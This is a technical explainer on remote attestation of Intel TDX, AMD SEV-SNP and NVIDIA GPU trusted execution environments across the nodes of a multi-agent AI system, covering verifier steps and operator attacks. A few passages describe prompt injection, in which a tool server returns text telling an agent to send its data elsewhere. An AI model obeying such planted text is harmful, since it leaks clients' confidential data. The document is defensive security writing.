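# Attesting trusted execution environments across the machines of an AI agent system

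## What attestation is and why a group of agents needs it from every machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that hardware isolates from the rest of the computer, including its operating system, and from the people who administer it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere on the network find out what software the TEE loaded. The hardware signs a report on that software, and the remote party checks the report before handing over anything secret. Engineers usually call the combination of TEEs and remote attestation confidential computing.

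Disk encryption protects stored data and network encryption protects data in transit, but a program has to decrypt its data to compute on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025), a white paper from the market-research firm IDC, presents the trusted execution environment (TEE) as a way to close this gap. A TEE keeps its data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

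The idea predates the cloud. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, traces it from the smart cards of the late 1960s through the Trusted Platform Module to Intel's SGX. The Trusted Platform Module is a chip that records a hash of each stage of a computer's start-up and signs the record. SGX put isolated regions inside the main processor in 2015. Phones have TEEs too, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, which handles biometric login and cryptographic keys (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). For cloud servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide a coarser form, the confidential virtual machine, in which the TEE encloses a complete virtual machine with its own operating system.

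### The operator as adversary

Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, mainly to protect films and other licensed content from the PC's owner. A data centre has more potential attackers. It runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware between them. The hypervisor can normally read and alter the memory of every virtual machine it hosts, so whoever runs it can too.

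*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey from Imperial College London (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), treats this operator as the main adversary. In its threat model, the operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the physical configuration of the hardware, and can read unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic and manipulate scheduling. Even if the operator is honest, an intruder with stolen administrator credentials has the same powers.

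A neighbouring tenant, meaning another customer on the same physical computer, is a weaker adversary. It cannot command the hypervisor, but it can infer things about its victim by timing the caches and memory bus they share. Forough and colleagues say TEEs protect only partially against this. They also count as adversaries outsiders who plant instructions in a document that an AI system will read (prompt injection). A TEE does little against prompt injection, because the software inside it is still the right software. A TEE also cannot guarantee that the software keeps running, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

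Isolation alone would not help a remote client much, because the client cannot see it. An operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential, or start a genuine TEE with altered software that copies the data out. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how attestation lets the client detect both. The platform computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact image it loaded. It then signs a document containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the hardware vendor. An ordinary virtual machine cannot produce this signature, and altered software produces a different hash.

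### The path of one report

The common vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the specifications of most internet protocols. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines an architecture called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS). In it, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence and issues an attestation result, and a relying party acts on the result. The verifier needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch that the hardware can measure and sign reliably, and a reference value provider to supply the hashes and version numbers it should expect to find.

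Suppose a machine in someone else's data centre asks a client's key server for the key to a set of encrypted records. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that the machine's signed report must include, so that the operator cannot reuse an old report. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the target environment (here the confidential virtual machine) from the attesting environment (here the processor and its firmware), which takes the measurements and signs them. They are kept separate because software that reported on itself could send false measurements. The signed report contains the launch measurement, the nonce and details of the hardware and firmware.

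The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurements with its reference values and applies its owner's policy. If everything passes, it signs an attestation result. The key server then applies its own policy and releases the key only if the machine satisfies that too. For example, a key server for medical records might refuse firmware that is one version behind, even if the verifier accepted it.

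These messages can take two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model saves work when many parties need to check the same machine, but the result can become outdated before it is used.

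Attestation can fail because the verifier rejects the evidence, the relying party rejects the result, or nobody can reach the verifier. If the verifier is unreachable, the machine gets no key even if nothing is wrong with it.

Who runs the verifier also matters, because a client who distrusts the operator gains nothing from a verdict that the operator signed. The relying party therefore stores the public key of a verifier it has chosen. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the verifier must provide evidence about itself before the relying party will accept its results.

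*The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that attestation proves the identity of the code but not that the code is harmless, and that a hash is "known good" only when it ties back to source code that somebody has audited and that others can rebuild to the same hash. If somebody poisons a language model's weights before they are loaded, the model will still pass every time. Martinez therefore goes too far in claiming that attestation proves security in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here's where to start*, written for the Confidential Computing Consortium (the industry group that promotes the technology). Forough and colleagues also list what the verdict depends on: hardware that behaves as specified (researchers have broken this assumption on several processors), sound cryptography, a verifier that works correctly, and measured code that is the code the client meant to trust.

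### From one machine to many

An agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little or no human intervention between them. It plans, calls external tools, keeps a memory and may hand parts of the work to other agents. A node is one machine, with its processors and accelerators, that runs part of an agent system. A mission is one bounded task that agents carry out over hours or days on a set of nodes.

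A small system can fit on a single platform. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which runs the orchestrator (the agent that divides up the work), the other agents' code and the language models together. It uses an AMD confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU with its own protected mode. The user sends one nonce and gets back reports for the platform and the GPU, so a single exchange covers the whole platform.

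In larger systems, an orchestrator hands subtasks to worker agents, the workers send prompts to model servers, and tool servers run the searches, database queries and code that the agents request. Each of these components may run in a different TEE on different hardware, and Forough and colleagues warn that a boundary drawn around one component does not automatically cover the others.

Suppose the client attests only the orchestrator's node. The orchestrator decrypts the records and passes extracts to the workers, which put them into prompts for a model server. If that server runs in an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can read the prompts, including the extracts, from the server's memory, even though the orchestrator's attestation report was clean.

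An operator who controls a tool server can also mislead the agents that call it by returning altered results, or text that tells an agent to send its data elsewhere. Agents decide what to do next based on the text they are given, so a false message from an unattested node can redirect an attested one. This doesn't change the attested node's software, so its next attestation report will still pass. Forough and colleagues report from Omega's evaluation that, without attestation, an attacker can also trivially impersonate tool servers connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and tools.

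For now, a client who wants to know about every machine needs evidence from every machine. Suppose the client has checked the orchestrator and the orchestrator has checked a worker. According to Forough and colleagues, whether the client can accept the worker on that basis depends on exactly what each report claimed and whether the orchestrator had authority to check others on the client's behalf. They add that no current TEE architecture supports such chains natively. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one attempt, CrossGuard, in which Intel and AMD TEEs in different clouds attest to each other through records on a blockchain. Even evidence from every machine establishes only which code runs at each step, not whether the client's original instructions survived all the handovers.

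### Practice in 2026, and other uses of the word

Bues reports a July 2025 IDC survey of 600 IT managers, in which 18.3% had confidential computing in production and 56.7% were piloting it. These figures probably overstate use across business as a whole, because all the respondents worked with confidential or regulated data every week and the Consortium sponsored the paper. More usefully, 84.5% of respondents named validating chains of attestation as a challenge, while only 21.3% named slower performance.

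Sources from 2026 suggest that confidential computing is much further along on single machines than across groups of machines. ABI Research's *Confidential Computing Expands from CPUs to GPUs, Containers, and Agentic AI* describes CPU-based confidential computing as closest to the mass market, GPU-based confidential computing as having strong momentum, and agent workflows as emerging. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026*, a recap of the group's conference, reports that Microsoft has moved its own token signing, payment processing and licensing keys into TEEs. According to the recap, Apple's Ivan Krstić believes that most AI inference systems in production reach at most the first of his four levels of trustworthiness. The recap also lists attestation across clouds and on-premises machines as an open problem.

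Apple's Private Cloud Compute may come closest to routine attestation of a whole fleet. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a public log, and a user's device will communicate only with nodes whose measurements match the log. So checking many machines is feasible, at least where one company controls the servers, the software and the device that does the checking. A client who rents machines from a stranger has none of those advantages. According to the same essay, attestation infrastructure in general does not work at scale, and few vendors publish the measurements a verifier needs for comparison. Forough and colleagues found no established end-to-end framework for agents.

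The word "attestation" is now also used for other things, which makes claims of adoption harder to interpret. RAND applies it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies it to a software check that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. In the paper's simulation, the check raised the share of model swaps stopped from 0% to 100%. But it used only comparisons and hashes within a single process. It produced no signed reports and did not measure the host, so an operator who controlled the host could alter both the checker and the agent.

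*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "attestation" in yet another sense. Its "behavioral attestation" is a monitor on each node of a computing cluster that signs records of what an agent does. The monitor can catch a hijacked agent running genuine software, which a launch measurement cannot. It also relies on the defender controlling the cluster, which a client who distrusts the operator cannot assume. From here on, "attestation" means evidence signed by hardware, unless the text names a software check.

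### A mission on sixteen nodes

Suppose a client wants a group of agents to analyse confidential records over 72 hours. The client rents 16 nodes with 8 GPUs each from a data-centre operator it does not trust. One node runs the orchestrator, and the other 15 run worker agents, model servers and tool servers. Each node runs its software inside a confidential virtual machine. The records arrive encrypted, and the client's key server, which is outside the data centre, releases keys only to nodes approved by a verifier the client has chosen. Each round of checks requires 144 reports, one for each of the 16 virtual machines and 128 GPUs.

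The client has three questions.

The verifier checks what is running on each node by comparing the node's launch measurement with a reference value. This may not be enough for agents, since the model, the prompt and the list of tools can all be loaded after launch.

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but not that it sits in the building the client is paying for or that sixteen reports came from sixteen different nodes. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible, and that a verifier can respond by trusting only the keys of specific devices rather than those of every device a manufacturer has made.

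A report that was accurate in the first hour may be largely out of date by the fiftieth. The client can request new reports, and asking every machine once an hour would produce 10,368 of them over the whole mission. But the launch measurement records what the processor loaded at the start, so if someone alters the software in the fifth hour, a new report can carry the same launch measurement as the old one.

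## What a processor's attestation report contains and how it is checked

Each of the sixteen nodes must produce a signed report on its own confidential virtual machine. Intel and AMD build these reports differently, but both kinds contain much the same information, and a verifier checks it in much the same order.

### How Intel TDX makes a report

Intel first built this kind of attestation for SGX, where the isolated region (an enclave) holds part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. A key on the machine signs a report of the enclave's identity, as Intel explains in its SGX documentation. TDX reuses this mechanism by running two small SGX enclaves that turn a hardware report into a form that an outside party can check. Intel (2023) sets out the steps in the specification for its TDX attestation libraries.

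During setup, before any client makes a request, the quoting enclave generates a key pair called the attestation key. A second enclave confirms that the quoting enclave runs on the same machine. It then derives the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which is unique to that processor and a given firmware level, and uses it to sign a statement containing a hash of the public attestation key. Intel issues the PCK's certificate, which chains up to Intel's root.

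When the hypervisor starts the virtual machine, Intel's TDX Module records a hash of the machine's initial contents, called the launch measurement. The module is software that runs in a special processor mode, which protects it from the hypervisor. It also keeps four runtime registers that software can add to but not overwrite. By convention, the virtual firmware adds to two of them during start-up, and the operating system and later software add to the other two.

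To get a report, the workload passes the module 64 bytes of arbitrary data, such as the verifier's nonce. The module combines them with the measurements, and the processor adds a measurement of the module itself and a message authentication code, a checksum made with a secret key. Only an enclave on the same machine can check that code, so a remote client can't yet verify the report. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report with the attestation key, producing what Intel calls a quote.

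The operator runs the service that hosts the quoting enclave, so it can withhold a quote, but it can't change one without invalidating the signature.

### How AMD SEV-SNP makes a report

AMD's chips contain a separate security processor, whose firmware launches and measures confidential virtual machines. Under AMD's firmware specification, the hypervisor opens a running hash, copies the initial data into the virtual machine's memory, and closes the hash. The firmware adds each piece of data to the hash as it is loaded. The client doesn't trust the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can't load anything extra at this stage without changing the launch measurement.

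The client also supplies an eight-byte policy, which nobody can change while the virtual machine exists. The policy sets whether the hypervisor may debug the machine, whether a helper called a migration agent may move it elsewhere, and the oldest firmware interface the machine will run on. The virtual machine can request a report at any time and, as on TDX, include 64 bytes of its own data in it.

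AMD's signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Edgeless Systems, which makes confidential-computing software, says the security processor derives this key from a secret in the chip and the version numbers of the bootloader, the security processor's operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the microcode. Reports that state different versions are therefore signed with different keys. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a root key for each product line signs an intermediate key, which signs the VCEK's certificate. That certificate lists the firmware versions and the chip's identifier.

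An AMD chip can compute signing keys only for its current firmware version and older ones, as enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* explains. A signature from the newest version's key therefore shows that the chip runs that version. Holding the certificate for that key isn't enough, because AMD will issue certificates for firmware it has not released yet so that operators can fetch them ahead of an update.

Cloud providers can instead use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), which they obtain from AMD and load onto their machines. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) places it under a separate intermediate key with the same root. deeglaze's draft standard, *AMD SEV-SNP CoRIM Profile*, pairs the VCEK with a chip identifier but the VLEK with a cloud provider identifier, so a client who wants to know that sixteen reports came from sixteen chips should ask for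 VCEK signatures. The software inside the virtual machine can choose between the two keys when it requests a report, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* from the Linux kernel project.

The main fields line up as follows. The AMD field sizes come from Debian's *abi.go*, a source file for software that reads these reports.

| Content | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD, 48 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes |
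| Runtime registers | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 48 bytes each | None |
| Firmware | 16 version numbers, plus a hash of the TDX Module | Version numbers of the firmware components |
| Debug flag | Bit 0 of the attributes | Bit 19 of the policy |
| Chip identity | Platform identifier in the quote's header | Chip identifier, also in the VCEK certificate |
| Free field | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Signature | ECDSA on curve P-256 | ECDSA on curve P-384 |

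Some fields in a validly signed report don't describe the software. For example, the hypervisor fills the "host data" field in AMD's report at launch. The signature shows only that the hypervisor supplied that value, so the field is useful only if the verifier knows what value to expect.

### The verifier's procedure

A verifier that has sent a nonce and received a report can work through seven steps, rejecting the node at the first failure.

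1. Follow the certificates from the signing key up to the root, and compare the root with a copy obtained from the manufacturer beforehand. The open-source code on docs.rs for AMD's chain tests that the root signed itself and that each certificate signed the next. Anyone can make a root that signs itself, though, so without the comparison an attacker could invent a whole report on a laptop and put a home-made root at the top.

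2. Check that the manufacturer has not revoked any of the certificates. If the verifier skips this, somebody who has extracted a key from one chip can go on signing false reports after the manufacturer has disowned the key. AMD's revocation list has a gap here. Every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero, and revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, so the list can't single out one chip. A verifier that learns of a leaked VCEK has to block that chip's identifier itself.

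3. Check the signature on the report. Otherwise the operator can take a genuine report and overwrite the launch measurement. On AMD the VCEK signs the report directly. On Intel the verifier also has to check the PCK's signature on the quoting enclave's statement, the hash of the attestation key inside it, and the measurement of the quoting enclave. An operator might otherwise load a quoting enclave of its own, get that enclave's key certified, and sign whatever it liked.

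4. Compare the free field with the nonce, or with a hash that includes the nonce. Otherwise the operator can reuse a report made before it altered the software. (The same field can also carry a public key for a secure connection.)

5. Read the debug flag. In debug mode on TDX, the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's private memory and processor state. An operator could start exactly the right software in this mode, and the launch measurement would still match. On AMD the verifier should also look for a migration agent, because AMD counts the agent as part of what the client has to trust and advises checking its report too.

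6. Compare the firmware versions with a minimum. If the verifier accepts any version, the operator can leave a machine on firmware with a published hole and use that hole to get at the data.

7. Compare the launch measurement, and any runtime registers in use, with the reference values. Without this step the verifier knows that it is dealing with a genuine, up-to-date TEE but has no idea what software is in it.

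Intel's verification library checks the certificates, revocation, signatures and firmware versions, but leaves the nonce, the debug flag and the virtual machine's measurements to the program that calls it. A program that accepts a node as soon as the library returns "OK" would therefore admit any software on a genuine, patched Intel machine, even in debug mode.

The expiry checks also need a clock that the attacker can't set. An attacker who set the clock back could supply a revocation list from before a chip's key leaked, and the list would still appear current. Intel suggests that a verifier without a trusted clock compare the revocation list's sequence number with a known value.

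### Deciding which firmware is new enough

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must be sound for the guarantee to hold. Intel calls the combination of patch versions of the platform's components the "TCB level", and the patching that raises it "TCB recovery". The version numbers rise only when an update matters for security, so two machines can run different builds of a component and still report the same number.

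The library compares these numbers component by component. If a TDX report gives versions v₁ to v₁₆ and a level requires minimums m₁ to m₁₆, the platform reaches that level only if vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every i, so a newer version of one component can't offset a version of another that is below its minimum.

Besides a plain yes or no, Intel's library can return a status indicating that the platform is out of date, that its hardware settings leave it exposed, or that the software inside needs extra hardening. The verifier's owner decides which of these to accept. Intel describes one policy that accepts an outdated platform for a grace period, and another that accepts an outdated platform if it already has the patches for a particular security advisory.

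If Intel announces a new TCB level on the second day of a 72-hour mission, a strict verifier would fail every unpatched node at its next check, possibly all sixteen at once, even though nothing on the nodes had changed. A grace period avoids this but gives the operator time to exploit the newly published vulnerability. For confidential records, a short grace period fixed before the mission starts seems a reasonable compromise.

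AMD's specification lets the hypervisor install newer or older firmware without disturbing the virtual machines running on it. A separate "commit" command blocks a return to earlier versions, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The host can also set the firmware version that appears in reports. Because of how AMD derives its keys, an operator should be able to understate this version but not overstate it.

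### Where reference values come from

The last step of the procedure is only as reliable as the list of hashes it uses. The most independent source for that list is a reproducible build, which yields exactly the same file whenever anyone compiles the same source code with the same tools. The client reads the source, builds the image, calculates the measurement the processor should produce on loading it, and stores that as the reference value. To get this value, the client has to trust only the people who wrote the build tools. But many builds aren't reproducible, because they depend on particular versions of libraries and tools that not everyone can get.

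More often, the software's publisher signs a release manifest that lists the correct hash for each version. The client then has to trust the publisher's signing key. AMD supports a version of this in hardware. The client can sign an "identity block" containing the expected launch measurement, the firmware checks the block at launch, and the report then identifies the client's key. A verifier that checks the key but not the image's version will accept any image the client ever signed, including old ones with known vulnerabilities.

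Manifests also have the weakness that a dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key, can sign a special version for one victim that nobody else will ever see. This is meant to be made visible by a transparency log, a public list that anyone can read and that its keeper can only add to. Tinfoil (2025), a company that offers services inside TEEs, publishes its measurements through Sigstore, a public log for software releases. Its client software checks them before connecting, much as Apple's devices do. A match shows that the hardware runs a published piece of code, which people can then inspect, though Tinfoil describes it as showing that the hardware runs "a trusted piece of code".

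Checking a single node usually requires reference values from several organisations. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) combines vendor signatures, lists of software components, manifests in a standard format and policy definitions into one baseline. Virtual firmware is particularly hard to check. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze writes that all cloud providers put their own firmware into confidential virtual machines, and argues that they must either publish its source or let customers supply their own. If a provider does neither, the client can record the firmware's hash and detect changes, but can't tell what the firmware does.

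The situation is better for lower-level components. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) lists AMD's SEV firmware and Intel's TDX Module among those that their makers have open-sourced. It still concludes that attestation alone isn't enough evidence unless users build and install the whole software stack themselves on hardware they can review.

### The argument for accountability

*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) points out that a matching hash doesn't show the code is good. Users who trusted nobody could in principle read all the source, rebuild it and match the hash, but the paper argues that this is impossible in practice. Reviewers miss serious flaws that are found years later. Cloud services also change often, commonly every week, and an urgent security patch can't wait for every user to read it.

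The paper therefore proposes a Code Transparency Service, a public ledger of signed claims. The ledger is meant to let anyone who later suspects a service find out exactly what code it ran and who approved it, rather than to catch all bad code in advance. A publisher signs a claim such as "this hash is version 12 of our server". The Code Transparency Service checks the claim against its registration rules, adds it to the ledger and returns a receipt. The client accepts a TEE only if the attested hash matches a claim that has a valid receipt.

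Receipts rely on a Merkle tree. The service hashes the claims in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one root hash remains, which it signs. A receipt contains the signed root and the hashes needed to compute that root from one claim, about twenty for a ledger of a million claims. A client can therefore check a receipt without contacting the service.

Suppose a provider, perhaps under government pressure, sends one user's traffic to a TEE running a variant of its software that copies out the conversations. The provider signs the variant as a security update, so the attestation and the signature both pass. But the user's software also requires a receipt, which the provider can get only by registering the variant where auditors can find it. Receipts for old versions stay valid, so the service can also issue a fresh receipt showing that a claim is still the latest in its series.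 If the provider has to attach a new one every day, it can hide an update for a day at most.

Publishers can take part without making their source code public if they store it where auditors can access it. If a build is reproducible, an auditor can repeat it and catch a dishonest build service. Otherwise, the publisher can run the build inside a TEE, which attests to the build's tools and inputs. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues did this for OpenSSL, NVIDIA's Triton server and three other open-source projects, changing only a few lines of each project's build file. Their prototype ledger registered 1,550 claims a second, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

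The paper accepts that blame can be assigned only after the data has leaked. It relies on deterrence, as with web certificates, where public logs led browser makers to drop authorities that broke the rules. But this deters only those with a reputation to lose, not a thief using a stolen signing key, because the ledger points to the key's owner. Deterrence also depends on auditing, which the paper expects only a limited number of organisations to do. The ledger itself might be falsified, although anyone with a copy can replay it and find the inconsistency. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), the revised version of *Confidential Computing Transparency*, concludes that transparency doesn't ensure security but is a significant improvement on naive trust.

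The argument is weaker for software that the client with sixteen nodes chose itself. A 72-hour mission doesn't need weekly updates, so the client can fix exact hashes for its own images beforehand and reject everything else. The argument is much stronger for the provider's virtual firmware and a vendor's model server. The client probably can't rebuild either of these, and it might have to accept a new version at short notice.

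### A one-line change to a start-up script

Suppose a worker node launches the agent from a start-up script. Someone adds a line to the script to send a copy of every prompt to an outside address.

On a TDX node, a verifier notices the new line only if it checks a register that covers the script. In the layout that Phala's *Attestation fields* describes for its own hosting platform, the launch measurement covers the operating system's initial state, the first three runtime registers cover the rest of the boot chain, and the fourth contains a hash of the application's configuration file. If the script is part of that file, the new line changes the fourth register but not the launch measurement or the other three registers. A verifier that compares only the launch measurement would pass the node, as would one that follows Phala's "quick verification", which covers the hardware and the free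 field but not the application.

Changing even one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, so the altered register looks nothing like the old one. The verifier can tell that something in the configuration changed, but not whether the new line steals prompts or corrects a spelling mistake. To find out, the client has to compare the two files.

An AMD report has no runtime registers, so the launch measurement has to cover the script. The client can put the script in the initial RAM disk, a small set of files that the kernel loads first. AMD's guide to attestation on these processors specifies the virtual firmware OVMF for clients who want to validate the RAM disk, the kernel and the kernel's settings. With this setup, the extra line changes the launch measurement and the node fails the check. If the script is instead on an ordinary disk that the virtual machine opens later, and nothing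 checks the disk's contents, the operator can edit the script without changing the report.

A change can also go undetected even when the script itself is measured. Suppose the original script downloads a settings file from a server and runs the commands in it, and someone edits that file to copy out the prompts. The script is the same, so every measurement matches on both Intel and AMD, and the node passes all seven steps. The client could prevent this by writing the file's expected hash into the script and having the script stop if the download doesn't match. Anyone who changed the file would then have to change the script too, which would alter the measurement.

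## Attesting GPUs and the links between them

A processor's report covers only the confidential virtual machine, but a language model runs mostly on a GPU, a separate device with its own memory and firmware. Forough and colleagues point out that a TEE in the main processor alone can use a GPU but can't protect the data in the GPU's memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that when a GPU is in its ordinary mode, the host's administrators can read and change that memory over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. A model server in the sixteen-node mission could therefore pass every step of the processor check while the operator copied prompts out of its GPU.

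NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. In this mode the GPU keeps its data in a region of memory that the host can't reach, and a firewall hides most of its control registers. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine agrees on encryption keys with the GPU. The GPU still can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The sender puts encrypted data there for the receiver to fetch and decrypt.

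### The GPU's own report

NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA's root.

Gu and colleagues traced how a verifier inside the virtual machine checks all this. The verifier collects the certificates but replaces the root with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked. Then it requests the report with a nonce and checks the signature. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block that identifies the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses those identifiers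 to download the matching reference files from a second NVIDIA service. It checks the signatures on the files and compares the measurements with the allowed values in them, and the GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so the client can't rebuild it to calculate the expected hashes and has to accept NVIDIA's reference values. The client can run the verifier itself, though it still needs to reach NVIDIA's online services, or it can send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service and rely on the signed answer. Spina and colleagues want operators to disclose arrangements like the second, because the client then trusts NVIDIA to run a service honestly as well as to make sound chips.

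A GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the model. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the driver sets up the encrypted session, attestation follows, and only then can programs run on the GPU. The model's weights are loaded onto the GPU after the first report, so evidence about them has to come from the virtual machine that loads them.

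In their 2026 draft framework for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, Spina and colleagues list four pieces of evidence to require from an accelerator:

- a report signed under the GPU maker's own root, giving the GPU model, firmware version, driver version and mode;
- firmware and driver versions no older than a set minimum;
- confirmation that confidential mode is on and the memory is protected;
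- a nonce calculated from the same inputs as the processor's nonce.

A verifier should check which confidential-computing mode the GPU is in. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode that keeps the encryption but lets developers read the GPU's performance counters, from which an attacker could infer what the GPU is doing. A verifier should reject this mode for confidential records, much as it rejects a processor report with the debug flag set. The client should also mark GPU attestation as mandatory, because under MITRE's draft, if attestation is optional and no GPU is present, the result is "not applicable" and the node can still pass.

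### What outsiders can inspect

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools. Most of the rest is closed, including the GPU's firmware and the CUDA runtime, through which programs send work to the GPU. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced together the design by reading patents, studying talks and intercepting the driver's exchanges with an H100. They still couldn't tell which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and another in its patents. They consider this uncertainty harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

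They also read the GPU's entire 16 MB register space, as a hostile host might. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. No public document explains what each register does, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving those fields readable is safe.

The more troubling results concern the paths data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands and replies but leaves most of their metadata readable. An operator can use this metadata to follow the status of each call, and might be able to repeat, drop or reorder calls by changing it. On another path, large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. Gu and colleagues reached no conclusion about the path that CUDA programs use, because the code is closed. This is a serious gap for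 a client running a model server, since the server's work passes through CUDA.

A GPU with these weaknesses would still pass attestation, because it runs exactly the firmware that NVIDIA released. Gu and colleagues reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA, and newer drivers may have fixed some of them. They tested one H100 at a time, so the results don't cover links between GPUs.

### Tying the GPU to the virtual machine

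Suppose the operator starts the correct confidential virtual machine on one computer but attaches a GPU with confidential mode switched off, and keeps a genuine GPU in confidential mode on a second computer. When the verifier asks for evidence, the operator returns the first computer's processor report and the second computer's GPU report. Both reports are genuine, but the processor and GPU they describe are in different computers, and the prompts go to the unprotected GPU.

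A verifier that checks both reports can't detect this unless something connects them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes its attestation service as checking the GPU's report and the processor's measurements as one bundle, but doesn't explain how the service confirms that both came from the same machine. Spina and colleagues rely on the shared nonce, which they expect to prevent "cross-device replay". The nonce rules out old reports, but it doesn't stop the operator from forwarding the current request to the second computer's GPU, which will sign the nonce.

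The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU offers a better connection. Only the GPU that took part in the key negotiation has the keys. If the virtual machine requests the report over that session and later sends prompts over the same session, both go to the same chip. The client can't observe the session, but it can check the code that does. The arrangement would work like this for a node with eight GPUs:

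1. The client's verifier sends a nonce n to the virtual machine.
2. Code covered by the launch measurement requests a report from each GPU over its session, using a nonce derived from n, and checks the reports R₁ to R₈.
3. If all eight pass, the code calculates h = H(n, R₁, …, R₈), where H is a hash function, and puts h in the free field of the processor's report.
4. The virtual machine sends the processor's report and all eight GPU reports to the verifier, which recalculates h and repeats the GPU checks itself.

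The launch measurement shows that the right checking code was loaded, and h shows which GPU reports the code accepted. The operator can't swap in a report from elsewhere without changing h, which would invalidate the processor's signature. If the code refuses to use any GPU it hasn't checked, the switch described above fails.

This arrangement requires more trust in the software inside the virtual machine than a side-by-side check does. An intruder who took over that software after launch could hash a borrowed report and present it as the node's own. Repeating the GPU checks outside the virtual machine protects the client if the checker inside has a bug or uses out-of-date reference files, but it doesn't catch a borrowed report, because that report is genuine. The extra work is only one hash and some forwarded data, so a client has little reason to choose just one of the two methods.

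The operator could also replace a GPU during the mission. Resetting a GPU destroys its session keys, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, and a replacement never had them, so the virtual machine's encrypted messages would fail. If the driver then sets up a new session, it could be with the replacement, so the software must attest the GPU again before sending it anything.

### Several GPUs in one node

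Each GPU has its own key and produces its own report. Spina and colleagues require a report from every GPU, along with the number of GPUs and the verdict on each, and fail the whole node if any GPU fails. On a node with eight GPUs, the verifier should also check that the eight device certificates differ. Otherwise an operator with only seven protected GPUs could submit one GPU's evidence twice.

A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. These results derive from the prompts, so the link needs protection too. On the Hopper generation of GPUs, a confidential virtual machine can have either one GPU or all eight in a node. The eight-GPU option, called Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic. Blackwell-generation GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic,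 for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine.

NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper described the Blackwell feature before users could use it. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and was told to wait for a later release. The user then confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. A client renting Blackwell machines should check the driver version as well as the chip.

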